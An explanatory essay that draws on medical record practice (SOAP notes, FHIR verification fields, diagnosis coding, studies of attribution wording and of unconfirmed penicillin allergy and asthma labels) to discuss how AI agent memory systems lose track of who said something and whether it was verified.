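# Reported claims and verified findings: what medical records can teach the design of AI memory

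## What do a medical record and an AI agent's memory have in common?

A medical record is the documents that a hospital or clinic keeps about one patient. Clinicians write down what the patient tells them, what they see and measure, what they think is wrong and what they plan to do about it. Other clinicians rely on those entries days or decades later. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running searches, editing files or approving requests. Many agents now also have a memory made up of short written entries about users, their colleagues and earlier work, which carry over from one conversation to the next.

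Both kinds of record are written for a reader who usually wasn't there when the information first came up. Both also mix information of very different reliability. A remark, a measurement and an educated guess can each become a line of four or five words, and the lines may look alike.

### What a patient's record contains

A medical record consists mostly of notes. A doctor, nurse, pharmacist or therapist writes one after seeing the patient, and a hospital stay ends with a discharge summary. Clinicians also keep a few running lists of the patient's current medicines and doses, allergies, and problems. The American Health Information Management Association defines the problem list broadly to include diagnoses, procedures and social circumstances. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* describes the list's purpose as giving practitioners a quick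 sense of the patient. But a line on a list, unlike a note, has very little room for the circumstances in which somebody said something.

More kinds of people read a medical record than write in it. *Clinician attitudes toward and use of electronic problem lists* names billing, research, quality measurement and legal defence among the uses of a record, along with clinical decisions and communication between providers. Patients in the United States have had a legal right to fast access to their whole record since April 2021, according to Wise (2024) in *For Whom the Note Scrolls*. Readers are also more distant from writers than they used to be. Altman, Lin and Earnest (2023), in *Problem-oriented documentation*, describe UCHealth, a Colorado health system where 18 hospitals and more than 600 outpatient clinics share a single electronic record, so a doctor who opens an allergy list there may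 never have met the person who filled it in.

### Weed's problem-oriented record

The layout of the modern note goes back to Lawrence Weed, an American physician and biochemist who grew worried in the 1950s about the haphazard way doctors in training recorded patient data. Hospitals at the time kept what Weed called source-oriented records. They filed nurses' notes, doctors' notes and laboratory reports separately, regardless of which illness each page concerned.

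Weed showed what was wrong with this in a 1971 lecture at Emory University, transcribed in HIStalk's *Larry Weed Internal Medicine Grand Rounds Transcript* (2022). He had borrowed a chart from the clinic that morning and tried, in front of the audience, to work out what the patient had. The first workup listed a stroke and an anxiety neurosis, but the chart held hip x-rays, tests for lupus and many blood chemistry tests, none of which fit either diagnosis. Weed concluded that the woman had at least ten problems, and that nobody could judge her care without spending hours guessing which test was for which problem.

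Weed (1968), in *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)*, had already proposed the remedy, which was a more organised record, more use of paramedical staff and a friendlier attitude to computers. Takeda's *What has Changed after Dr. Lawrence Weed's paper in 1968?* quotes passages from Weed's early writings that explain what the organised record was meant to achieve. Weed wanted to keep many simultaneous problems in order by listing each one separately within a single lifelong record. He also wanted care to continue smoothly when a new physician took over, and thought a complete record "essential to reliable continuity of medical care, even with the same physician".

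*An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care* (Froom, 1977) describes the four parts of the resulting problem-oriented record. Clinicians first collect a defined set of information about every patient (history, examination, laboratory results). They then use it to draw up a numbered problem list, write a plan for each problem, and write progress notes that carry the same numbers as the list.

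The rule for the problem list is the part most relevant to AI memory. A problem is "anything that requires management or diagnostic workup", and the clinician records it only as specifically as he or she understands it that day. In Froom's example, a doctor who suspects a duodenal ulcer writes "abdominal pain". The doctor closes that entry and adds "duodenal ulcer" only after an endoscopy has shown the ulcer. A teaching handout, Stritch School of Medicine's *Problem-Oriented Medical Record (POMR)*, follows a longer case. A student admits a confused, vomiting patient and lists six separate abnormalities. The next day, all six become one problem, uremia, which is the build-up of waste in the blood when the kidneys fail. Four days later, a biopsy identifies the underlying kidney disease. Each change on the list is dated so that the reader can find the progress note that explains it.

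Weed told his Emory audience that the problem list should contain no "rule-outs, question marks, or probables", which belonged in the plan. His example was a trainee who had written "rule out diabetes" as problem number five. Once the glucose test came back normal, the team would regard the matter as cleared up and send the patient home. "Cleared it up? She never had it," Weed said. Her actual complaint, which the trainee could no longer recall, was still there but not on the list. In many present-day records, clinicians can instead enter a doubtful diagnosis with a certainty label, such as "suspected".

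Medical schools adopted the system quickly, on little evidence. Froom found only two studies comparing it with the older kind of record, and neither showed an advantage. One looked at how a hospital managed anemia before and after the change, but critics reasonably objected that the hospital had barely put the system in place. The other timed people answering ten factual questions from each kind of chart and found no difference in speed or accuracy. Doctors have also resisted the work it requires. Takeda reports that PROMIS, the computer system Weed built around these ideas, was never widely accepted, partly because physicians disliked having to structure what they entered. At UCHealth, primary care clinics used the problem-by-problem tool supplied with their software in fewer than 10% of visits, until Altman and colleagues built an easier one.

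Stephen Goldfinger, a physician who called himself a believer in the system, made a different criticism in 1973. In a passage reprinted in Schwartz and Schreiner's *Remembering the Classics*, he complained that the system put too little emphasis on the accuracy of the data. This seems the more serious objection, because a tidy structure makes entries easier to find whether or not they are accurate.

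### The four headings of a note

Within each progress note, Weed wanted the same order every time: the patient's point of view, then the objective data, then the clinician's interpretation and the next step. The headings became Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan, or SOAP. An invented example:

> **Subjective:** Sore throat and fever for three days. Says she is allergic to penicillin; her mother told her she got a rash after taking it as a small child.
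>
> **Objective:** Temperature 38.6 °C. Tonsils swollen, with white patches. Rapid test for streptococcus positive.
>
> **Assessment:** Streptococcal throat infection.
>
> **Plan:** Azithromycin instead of penicillin. Refer for penicillin allergy testing after recovery.

Weed had stopped filing pages by source, but SOAP separates information by source within each note, where it is more useful. A reader can immediately see that the temperature came from a thermometer and the allergy was reported by the patient, whose mother had told her about it. The reference work StatPearls (2024) explains the distinction as one between symptoms and signs. "Stomach pain" is a symptom the patient describes and goes under Subjective, while tenderness the doctor finds by pressing the abdomen is a sign and goes under Objective.

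The division between Subjective and Objective is less strict than that suggests. StatPearls allows clinicians to list allergies under either heading, and it counts the review of other clinicians' documentation as objective data. The next doctor could therefore read about the penicillin allergy in this note and correctly enter it under Objective, even though nobody has examined the patient for it. StatPearls also notes that SOAP has no built-in way to show change over time. Some clinicians add an E, for evaluation, as a reminder to check whether the plan worked.

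Now suppose the doctor who wrote the note also adds "Penicillin: rash" to the patient's allergy list. The entry is accurate as far as it goes, but it leaves out the word "says" and any mention of the mother or the small child.

### How an AI agent remembers

Training sets a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. For the model to use something from a conversation a week later, software has to store it and put it back into the text the model receives.

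*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) provides a case that shows each step. The conversations are test sessions that Kwon wrote. Early in each one, someone mentions that a colleague, Alice, was promoted to admin, a role with wide permissions over a computer system, and the talk then turns to other things.

The next step is consolidation, in which a memory product has a language model pick out what looks worth keeping from the conversation and rewrite it as short, self-contained statements. Kwon tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem. The rewriting also tends to drop phrases like "a user mentioned". In Kwon's sessions, the resulting entry stated that Alice "was promoted to admin and is handling deploys" (releases of new software). The product saves the entry in the memory store, the database or set of files that holds the agent's information between sessions.

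In a later session, the agent receives a request that depends on Alice's permissions. In a step called retrieval, software searches the store for relevant entries and adds them to the model's input. The agent then acts, which in Kwon's setting means granting the request, denying it or passing it to a human.

Meanwhile, in a session the agent never saw, somebody revoked Alice's role. She is now a viewer, with much narrower permissions. The remark about her promotion was true when it was made, and no one has lied to the agent or attacked it.

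Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, put the same sequence into symbols. Let *M* be the contents of the memory store and *φ* the new material from a session. A formation step *F* extracts candidate entries, and an evolution step *E* merges them with what is already there, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless:

*M*(new) = *E*(*F*(*M*, *φ*))

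Kwon's "consolidation" covers both operations. Later, given what the agent currently observes, *o*, and its task, *Q*, a retrieval step *R* returns a selection *m* from the store, and the agent's policy *π* turns all of this into an action *a*:

*m* = *R*(*M*, *o*, *Q*), and *a* = *π*(*o*, *m*, *Q*)

The second line does not include the original material *φ*. In a new session, *o* no longer includes the old conversation, so anything *F* and *E* left out cannot affect the action.

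Memory designs vary considerably. The store may be a plain text file, a database that software searches by similarity of meaning, or a graph of linked facts. Hu and colleagues also cover memory held in a model's parameters or internal states, which nobody can read as text. Not every system rewrites what it stores; for comparison, Kwon included one that keeps each turn of the conversation word for word.

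### Claims, findings, assessments and verification

Four terms make it possible to talk about the throat infection and the promotion in the same way.

| Term | Meaning | The patient | The colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported claim | A statement recorded because someone made it | She says she is allergic to penicillin | A user says Alice "was promoted to admin" |
| Finding | Something the recorder or an instrument observed directly | A temperature of 38.6 °C; a positive streptococcus test | A lookup in the staff directory returns "viewer" |
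| Assessment | A conclusion drawn from claims and findings | Streptococcal throat infection | The agent's inference that Alice may release software |
| Verification | A check of a claim against evidence that does not derive from the claim itself | An allergy test | Comparing the remark with the directory before acting on it |

"Reported" describes how an entry came about and does not imply doubt. Patients are the only source for much of what a doctor needs to know, and most of what users tell an agent about their own work is presumably true. Because the category depends on how the entry came about, information can change category when it is passed on. The positive streptococcus test is a finding for the clinic that ran it, but if the patient mentions it to another doctor next month, that doctor has a reported claim. Likewise, if a user types "the directory has Alice down as admin", the agent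 has only a claim about a finding, because it has not looked anything up itself.

The evidence must not derive from the claim it supports, a condition that is easy to overlook. If a second hospital also lists the penicillin allergy, its staff probably got it by asking the same patient, so the second record isn't independent confirmation. Similarly, two memory entries that go back to one remark about Alice are no stronger evidence than one. A check also holds only for its date. A directory lookup on the day of the promotion would have correctly returned "admin", but that result would have been out of date after the revocation.

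### The reader who was not there

Weed disliked the word "impression", which doctors used for their provisional conclusions, because a reader needed the author's help to interpret one. The author is usually unavailable and may not remember. Weed told his audience that no one asks a bank teller how much money Mr. Jones brought in two weeks ago. His phrase about "the same physician" extends the point to doctors who reread their own notes after some months and understand them little better than strangers would. An agent starts every session in that position, because even if the same model wrote the entry about Alice, it has only the entry to go on.

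Mark Schreiner, a physician, has described the effect from the patient's side. For years the first item on his own problem list was "history of thyroid cancer". Surgeons had removed a benign nodule in 2003, and the laboratory had happened to find tiny cancers in the tissue, none of which ever required treatment. As he recounts in Schwartz and Schreiner, many later appointments began with a doctor asking about the cancer. The entry had some basis, but it lacked the detail a new doctor needed to see how little the cancer mattered, and Schreiner found it hard to get the record corrected.

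The patient was at least in the room and could object. A doctor who wonders about "Penicillin: rash" can ask him what happened, and can usually open the old note and see that the claim came from his mother. The agent may have neither option. Alice may not be part of the conversation in which her permissions matter, and if the memory store holds only the rewritten sentence, the agent has no earlier text to check.

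## How do clinicians mark who said something and how sure they are?

Clinicians mark source and certainty mainly through their choice of words in free-text notes. Record software adds a few fields for the same purpose. Both kinds of mark can disappear when a hospital turns the record into billing codes. The invented note below contains most of the usual wording. A 78-year-old man has come to an emergency department with a fever, and the doctor writes:

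> History mostly from his daughter, who lives with him. She reports four days of cough and says he finished an antibiotic last week, "the pink one". He denies chest pain.
>
> Temperature 38.9 °C. Crackles at the base of the right lung. Chest x-ray: faint shadow in the same area, possibly old.
>
> Probable pneumonia. Heart failure also possible.

### Wording in the free text

The note begins by naming the informant, the person who supplied the history, so the next doctor knows whom to phone about the antibiotic. Knowing who gave the history also helps the doctor judge what that person could have known. The daughter could hear her father cough, but only he could feel whether his chest hurt.

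The doctor could not tell which drug the daughter meant by "the pink one", so the note keeps her words in quotation marks. Writing "amoxicillin" would have been a guess, and a later reader could not have recognised it as one.

Clinicians usually attribute a statement to the patient with a verb such as "reports" or "denies". In *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024) searched 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals in one US health system for 13 words and phrases of this sort. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42% of the notes, "states" in 21% and "per patient" in 7%. In medical usage "denies" records a negative answer, though it may sound like an accusation to an outsider. "Denies chest pain" means that somebody asked. If a note never mentions chest pain, the reader can't tell whether the patient had none or nobody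 raised it.

These verbs can mark where information came from, which linguists call evidentiality, and how certain the writer is, which they call epistemic modality. Lee and colleagues illustrate the first with a patient who "reports" ten hours of numbness and the second with one who "claims" she took her insulin. Both verbs attribute the statement to the patient, but "claims" also suggests that the doctor doubts it.

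Doctors use a different vocabulary for their own conclusions. A differential diagnosis is the list of illnesses that could explain the findings. The working diagnosis is the one they act on while they wait for more evidence, and they call a diagnosis confirmed once the evidence settles it. In the note above, pneumonia is the working diagnosis and heart failure is still on the differential. The doctor attaches no number to "probable", so one reader may take it to mean 60% and another 90%.

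### Status and provenance fields

Software needs more regular markers than verbs. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard published by the organisation HL7 for exchanging health records between computer systems. It has a field called verificationStatus for diagnoses, which it calls conditions, and another for allergies. The two fields share most of their values but define some of them differently.

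| Value | For a condition | For an allergy |
|---|---|---|
| unconfirmed | Too little evidence to assert that the patient has it | Nobody has objectively verified it |
| provisional (a type of unconfirmed) | A tentative diagnosis, still under consideration | Not used |
| differential (a type of unconfirmed) | One of several candidates, usually mutually exclusive | Not used |
| presumed (a type of unconfirmed) | Not used | The available information makes it very likely |
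| confirmed | Enough evidence to assert that the patient has it | Objectively verified, for instance by testing, re-exposure or observation |
| refuted | Later evidence has ruled it out | Disputed or disproved with enough certainty to set it aside |
| entered-in-error | The entry was a mistake and is not valid | The entry was a mistake and is not valid |

The doctor in the example could enter pneumonia as provisional and heart failure as differential. HL7 places both values under "unconfirmed", so a program that supports only the broader category can still treat both diagnoses as unconfirmed.

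"Refuted" addresses the problem in Weed's "rule out diabetes" example, so the record can keep diabetes as a diagnosis doctors considered and excluded. "Entered-in-error" is for mistakes such as a nurse typing an allergy into the wrong patient's record.

HL7 sets a stricter standard for confirming an allergy than for confirming a condition. A doctor may confirm pneumonia on "sufficient evidence", which leaves room for judgement, but a confirmed allergy requires objective verification. The penicillin rash that a mother described to her daughter years later would therefore count as unconfirmed, or as presumed if the doctor found the story convincing. Marking an allergy as refuted can require less evidence, since HL7 allows a clinician to do so without testing the patient or giving the drug again.

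None of these values identifies who made the statement. An unconfirmed allergy might come from the patient, a relative or another hospital's letter. FHIR has other fields in the same entry for the source of the information and for whoever recorded it, so a hospital can show that the patient reported the penicillin allergy and a nurse recorded it. A separate type of record, called Provenance, points to the entry it describes and can list the people, organisations or devices involved, what they did and when, and any earlier documents they used. It can also carry a digital signature.

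### One probable pneumonia under two coding rules

US hospitals and clinics also translate diagnoses into codes from a classification called ICD-10-CM. The codes go on bills, and researchers and health agencies use them to count diseases. Federal law requires the staff who assign the codes, called coders, to follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) from two federal agencies, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). The current version took effect on October 1, 2026.

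Suppose the hospital admits the man and gives him antibiotics, but his x-ray never becomes clearer and the discharge summary still reads "probable pneumonia". For inpatients, CMS and NCHS instruct the coder to "code the condition as if it existed or was established", so he gets the same code as if the pneumonia were certain. The instruction also covers "suspected", "questionable", "possible" and "still to be ruled out". A diagnosis the doctor thought rather unlikely can therefore be coded the same way as a near-certain one.

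Now suppose the man goes to an outpatient clinic instead, where a doctor makes the same findings and writes the same two words. The coder may not enter pneumonia, because the guidelines' outpatient rule forbids coding a disease described with terms such as "probable", "suspected" or "working diagnosis". The coder must instead use whatever is most certain about that visit, which here would be the cough, the fever or the abnormal x-ray. The coder could enter pneumonia if a physician's final report on the x-ray had confirmed it before coding began.

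So the same evidence and wording are coded as a disease in one setting and as a set of symptoms in the other. Both versions can even appear in the billing for a single hospital stay. RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*, an article in the billing trade press, notes that the inpatient rule applies to the hospital's bill but not to professional billing, which covers the physician's own services.

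CMS and NCHS justify the inpatient rule on the grounds that a suspected illness calls for nearly the same tests, observation and first treatment as an established one. It seems fair, then, to pay a hospital about as much for treating probable pneumonia as for treating definite pneumonia. But the code then records what the hospital did more reliably than what the patient had. A researcher who counts pneumonia admissions from billing data will include this man, and will find the word "probable" only by going back to the discharge summary.

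Under a related rule, if the doctor had written "pneumonia or heart failure", the coder would enter both as if confirmed, even though the doctor believed only one was present. Inpatient coders also leave out abnormal laboratory or x-ray results unless the doctor has indicated that they matter, so the coded record can include a tentative assessment but omit the finding behind it.

CMS and NCHS do preserve uncertainty in other places. Their section on HIV is headed "Code only confirmed cases", presumably because a false HIV diagnosis could harm a patient for years. Hospitals also have to report whether each condition was present on admission, and coders have two codes for when this is unknown. "U" means that the documentation is insufficient, and "W" means that the clinician has considered the question and cannot determine the answer. Before entering "U", a coder can ask the doctor, but asking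 again is unlikely to help with a "W". The inpatient rule has no similar codes for how certain the diagnosis itself is.

### The objection that attribution conveys disbelief

The main objection to attributing as much as possible is that "she says she has a headache" can sound more sceptical than "she has a headache", and doctors may direct this scepticism at some patients more than others.

Beach, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice*, searched the records of an academic internal medicine clinic for signs of such injustice. They first read 600 notes and identified three features that might suggest disbelief: quotation marks, as in a patient who had a "reaction" to a medicine; a short list of judgement words, such as "claims" and "insists"; and evidentials, phrases that present the patient's experience as hearsay. They then used software to count all three in 9,251 notes by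 165 physicians about 3,374 patients, of whom 74% were Black and 58% were women.

Notes about Black patients had 48% higher odds of containing a quotation than notes about white patients (95% confidence interval 20% to 83%), and 25% higher odds of containing a judgement word (2% to 53%). They also contained 0.32 more evidentials per note. Notes about women had 22% higher odds of containing a quotation than notes about men, but did not differ in judgement words or evidentials.

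The raw gap in evidentials between Black and white patients was much larger, at 1.52 per note. Most of it disappeared once the analysis accounted for which physician wrote each note. Some physicians use more evidentials for all their patients, and Black patients were more likely to see those physicians. This suggests that much attribution is a personal writing habit. Beach and her co-authors reply that racial bias could have produced the habit, which is possible, but they can't determine that from their data.

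Larger studies have found similar differences. Lee and colleagues found at least one of their 13 search terms in 71% of admission notes, and the adjusted odds of finding one were 21% higher for Black patients than for white patients. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, analysed 13 million notes by about 12,000 clinicians and counted only terms that openly undermine a patient's credibility, such as "claims", "insists", "malingering" and "poor historian" (medical slang for a patient who gives an unclear account). These terms appeared in only 0.82% of notes, but the adjusted odds of their use were 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and the odds of praise such as "good historian" were 18% lower. The overall odds of undermining terms were about the same for Hispanic patients as for white patients, and 15%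 lower for Asian patients.

It takes an experiment, not a word count, to show whether the wording of a record affects anyone's care. Anna Goddu and colleagues ran one in 2018, using two versions of a note about an invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who comes to an emergency department in severe pain. Both versions give the same medical information, but one says that he is "insisting" that his pain is "still a 10" and that he "refuses" his oxygen mask. It also mentions that he had been with friends outside a McDonald's. The researchers based this wording on real records from their own medical centre. *Beyond Words* (2026), an article on medical education, now recommends the two notes for teaching.

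They randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) to read one version or the other. On a scale of attitudes towards the patient from 7 to 35, those who read the stigmatising note averaged 20.3, against 25.1 for the neutral note. The researchers also scored the residents' choices of pain treatment from 2 to 7, with higher scores for stronger treatment. The average was 4.7 for the stigmatising note and 5.3 for the neutral one. Many readers noticed the tone, too. Only 45% of those who read the stigmatising note thought its author had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient, compared with 88% for the neutral note.

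This is good evidence that the wording of a note can change how the next doctor treats a patient, at least in a hypothetical case. It is much weaker evidence about attribution, because the two notes differed in roughly 20 ways. The study cannot separate the effect of "insisting" from that of other details, such as the mention of McDonald's, the phrase "narcotic dependent" or the description of a girlfriend with her shoes on the bed.

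A single phrase can sometimes affect how clinicians judge a patient. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (2021) discusses earlier experiments in which clinicians who read about a "substance abuser" were more inclined to blame the person than those who read about a person "having a substance use disorder". But "substance abuser" is a label for the patient's character, unlike "she reports".

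### Is neutral attribution different?

One reply to this objection is that clinicians can name a source without casting doubt on it by using "says" and "reports" instead of "claims" and "insists". Participants in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, a qualitative study whose groups included patients and medical educators, recommended roughly this. They also recommended avoiding "complains" and "denies", and suggested "does not report" for a negative answer. They disagreed about quotation marks, which preserve the patient's exact words but can look sarcastic. In the sickle cell experiment, some trainees thought quoting the patient showed empathy, while others took the quotes as a hint that he was making things up.

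Researchers also disagree about whether the plain verbs express doubt. Beach and colleagues left evidentials and quotations out of their 2025 analysis because clinicians often use them without expressing explicit doubt. Lee and colleagues included "reports" and "denies" in their definition of doubt language. *Beyond Words* contrasts a patient "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain", and describes the second as a subjective and even suspicious account. These different definitions probably explain most of the gap between 71% and 0.82%, although the two studies also covered different kinds of notes. "Claims" appeared in only 0.27% of Lee's sample.

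Lee and colleagues suggest replacing "the patient claims she took her insulin" with the "more neutral" "the patient took her insulin". This removes the insinuation, but it also removes the source, and the doctor did not watch her take it. A colleague who sees high blood sugar in a patient who "took her insulin" may well conclude that the dose is too low and raise it. If she had missed several doses, the higher dose could be dangerous once she takes it as prescribed. In another of their examples, a patient has a history of an irregular heartbeat "per patient", but her records don't mention it. The suggested version drops "per patient" and states the history as fact. Both rewrites are unsupported upgrades, meaning that they give a claim more standing than its source justifies. "The patient reports taking her insulin" would keep the source without the insinuation.

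It is uncertain whether readers would take that sentence neutrally. No experiment seems to have changed only the attribution in a note and measured what the next clinician did. Lee and colleagues write that more work is needed to find out whether such language conveys doubt to later readers. It is reasonable to think "reports" does less damage than "claims", since it carries no judgement in ordinary English and clinicians see it in four admission notes out of ten, but the evidence for this is mostly expert opinion and interviewees' preferences.

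Inconsistent attribution may also be part of the problem. If a doctor writes "has a headache" about one patient and "says she has a headache" about the next, a reader may see a meaning in the difference that the doctor didn't intend. Attributing every patient's statements in the same way would remove that contrast. A labelled field, in a medical record or an AI agent's memory, could make this easier because it doesn't depend on the writer's choice of verb. Nobody appears to have tested this in hospitals either.

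Doctors sometimes have good reason to doubt what they hear. Beach and colleagues suggest that they describe the actual difficulty, such as "patient is uncertain of some details", instead of writing "poor historian". Participants in the *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* study likewise preferred an explanation to the label "noncompliant". In their example, a man misses his insulin on most days because he has nowhere to refrigerate it at work, a problem the next doctor can try to solve.

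## Are entries recorded as objective or established actually verified?

Many entries recorded as objective or established have not been verified. The headings Subjective and Objective sort information by where it came from, though readers can easily take them to rank the doctor's examination above the patient's word. A doctor can record an examination that never took place, and a patient can be right about a pain that no instrument detects. When researchers tested two common long-standing entries, asthma and penicillin allergy, they could not confirm a large share of them, even though years in the record may make such entries look more reliable.

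### Comparing notes with recordings

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, compared emergency doctors' notes with what the doctors had actually done. They looked at the review of systems, which belongs under Subjective in the note, and the physical examination, which belongs under Objective. The review of systems is a series of questions about symptoms in each body system, such as the heart, the skin or the gut.

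The data cover nine doctors in specialist training at two teaching hospitals. The doctors had agreed to be observed, believing the study was about how they spent their time. Three others withdrew when they learned its real purpose. Twelve observers, ten of them specially trained undergraduates, followed the doctors through 180 patient encounters. They recorded the conversations and marked each step of the examination on a checklist. The researchers then compared the recordings and checklists with the final notes.

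The recordings supported 755 of the 1,961 body systems documented in the review of systems, or 38.5%. The observers confirmed 760 of the 1,429 systems documented in the physical examination, or 53.2%. The median note covered symptoms in 14 systems, while the median conversation covered five.

The 38.5% depends heavily on one stock phrase. In 97 of 177 encounters, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent, and the researchers counted this as a statement about all 14 systems. When they ignored the phrase, the recordings supported 54.2% of the systems that doctors had listed individually. By that measure, the recordings supported the Subjective and Objective parts of the notes about equally well.

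An uncorroborated entry may still be true. The student observers may have missed things that a physician would notice, and doctors sometimes saw patients when no observer was with them. Senior doctors could also edit the notes, so some entries may describe an examination by somebody the observers weren't following. Even if nobody did the examination, the entry may be correct. Most people with stomach pain have normal ears, so a doctor who writes "ears normal" without looking will usually be right, but the entry still isn't a finding because nobody observed anything.

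Most of the gaps were in areas unrelated to the patient's complaint. When patients came in with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers failed to confirm the documented examination of those areas in only 3 of 55 cases, compared with 27 of 33 for the ears, nose and throat. This is fairly reassuring about the care those patients received that day, but less so for anyone who later reads the note for a different reason. If one of the patients returns with an ear problem, the next doctor may take the earlier "normal" as evidence that the problem is new.

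US payment rules at the time rewarded long reviews and examinations, and record software can fill in normal results from a template or an earlier note. Berdahl and colleagues could not measure how much either contributed. Nine doctors from one training programme are also too few to give a general rate.

Notes can also contradict what people said. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 bedside discussions on surgical wards at two Australian hospitals. Of 1,230 points that reviewers classed as major, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient told the team "I still feel nauseous", but the note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". In one discussion, the team gave the previous day's output from two drains as 100 and 20 millilitres, but the note lists 600 and 280.

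### What a penicillin allergy label is worth

Penicillin allergy is the most commonly reported allergy in healthcare. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, summarises a meta-analysis of 174 studies that put its prevalence at 9.4% worldwide, though much of the data came from hospitals and rich countries. Counts of whole populations can be lower. *Exploring spurious penicillin allergy prevalence in general practices in North Wales* (Tam, Boothman and colleagues, 2026) found the label in the records of 7.3% of 710,418 people. *Epidemiology of penicillin allergy labels in a general Swedish population* (Csuth, Jenmalm and Garvey, 2026) found it in 2.8% of about 1.1 million. Recording conventions probably explain part of the difference, since Swedish guidelines advise against recording an allergy for a nonspecific rash that doesn't itch.

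Most people with a penicillin allergy label can take the drug safely. In the largest recent study, *Direct Oral Challenge for Penicillin Allergy* (Mitri, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026), 1,573 patients took a supervised dose at 40 hospitals in eight countries, and only 71 (4.5%) reacted. However, staff first assessed each patient's history and considered the dose only for those at low risk, according to CIDRAP's *Studies support use of direct oral challenge for penicillin allergy delabeling*.

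Other studies give different rates, depending on whom they tested and how. *Prevalence of Positive Penicillin Allergy Testing in Hospitalized Adult Patients* (Ouranos, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) pooled 46 studies of inpatients and estimated that 3.15% have a positive skin test and 1.19% react to an oral dose. At the high end, *Management of Beta-Lactam Antibiotics Allergy* reports confirmed allergy in 18.3% of 471 patients investigated for allergy to penicillins and related drugs.

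CDC's *Clinical Features of Penicillin Allergy* also gives a figure of under 1%, but applies it in one place to people who report the allergy and in another to patients in general. If the second use is correct, up to a tenth of people who report the allergy could actually have it, which fits the other studies better.

Some penicillin allergy labels were wrong from the start because somebody mistook a symptom of the infection, or an ordinary side effect of the drug, for an allergic reaction, as *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom* explains. Others were once right but may no longer be, since 80% of patients with the type of allergy that can cause immediate reactions become tolerant after a decade, according to *Evaluation and Management of Penicillin Allergy*.

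To work out what the label is worth as evidence, one has to compare people who have it with people who don't, and most studies test only the first group. An older one tested both. *Clinical experience with penicillin skin testing in a large inner-city STD clinic* (1993) reports skin tests on 5,063 patients in Baltimore who needed penicillin, whether or not they had a history of allergy to it. Its percentages give roughly these counts:

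| | Positive skin test | Negative skin test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of penicillin allergy | 55 | 721 | 776 |
| No such history | 73 | 4,214 | 4,287 |
| Total | 128 | 4,935 | 5,063 |

Before asking about allergies, a doctor at this clinic could have put a patient's chance of a positive test at 2.5% (128 in 5,063). For a patient with a history of allergy, the chance was 7.1%. The history multiplied the odds by roughly three, from about 1:39 to about 1:13. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio. It also equals the share of people with a history among those who tested positive (43%) divided by the share among those who tested negative (15%).

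A factor of three is weak evidence. The lack of a history was also weak reassurance, because 73 of the 128 people who tested positive didn't have one. The kind of reaction mattered about as much as whether there had been one. Of people with a history of anaphylaxis (a severe, whole-body reaction), 17.3% tested positive, compared with 12.4% of those with a history of hives and only 4% of those with a history of a more general rash.

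The entry "Penicillin: rash" for the patient with the sore throat could mean hives or a general rash, so a reader can't tell which of the last two figures applies to her. Many entries contain even less detail. In North Wales, only 35% of the 1,823 entries that Tam and colleagues reviewed described the reaction. In Sweden, Csuth and colleagues could not tell who had entered 43% of the more detailed labels, and allergy or dermatology clinics had entered fewer than 4%.

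The skin tests behind the Baltimore figures can miss an allergy. Among people who tested negative and then took penicillin, 2.9% of those with a history of penicillin allergy had an acute reaction, compared with 0.5% of those without one. The data are also more than 30 years old, and the immediate type of allergy has been getting rarer, so the chances of an allergy may be lower today.

A doctor can still be right to respect an allergy label that is probably wrong. If another antibiotic would work as well, even a small risk of anaphylaxis may justify using it instead. But choosing the alternative as a precaution doesn't make the allergy any better established.

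### Retesting people with asthma

In *Reevaluation of Diagnosis in Adults With Physician-Diagnosed Asthma*, Aaron, Vandemheen and colleagues (2017) tested whether physicians' diagnoses of asthma could be confirmed. They called random telephone numbers in ten Canadian cities to recruit adults who said a physician had diagnosed them with asthma within the past five years. The researchers measured the participants' breathing and tested whether their airways narrowed too readily, while gradually stopping any daily asthma medicines they took.

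Of the 613 people with conclusive evaluations, 203 (33.1%) had no sign of current asthma. Twelve participants had a different, serious condition that a doctor had mistaken for asthma. MDedge's *Asthma ruled out in 33% of diagnosed adults* lists four cases of heart disease among these twelve. After another year, 181 people still showed no evidence of asthma. *(Correcting) misdiagnoses of asthma* describes an earlier cohort with a similar result, in which 150 of 496 diagnosed adults did not have asthma.

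Asthma can go away, and some of the 203 had probably recovered, so this doesn't mean that a third of the diagnoses were mistakes. Either way, their records listed asthma they didn't have, and 35% of them were taking asthma medicine every day.

Aaron and colleagues also asked the original physicians how they had reached the diagnosis. Among people who turned out not to have current asthma, 43.8% had had their airflow tested at the time of diagnosis, compared with 55.6% of those whose asthma the study confirmed. By a rough calculation from these figures, about 30% of the diagnoses made with a test were not confirmed, against about 40% of those made without one, so an initial test helped only a little. One reason may be that asthma comes and goes. Another is that no single test is definitive, as Beasley and Noble (2024) point out in *Time for the lens to focus on diagnostic algorithms in asthma*.

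### When the patient is the best source

The patient's report is the only direct evidence of pain, nausea or dizziness. A scan may show a likely cause of pain, and a nurse may see the patient wince, but neither can measure how much it hurts. A normal scan doesn't rule out pain. A clinician can, however, check with the patient whether the record matches what they reported.

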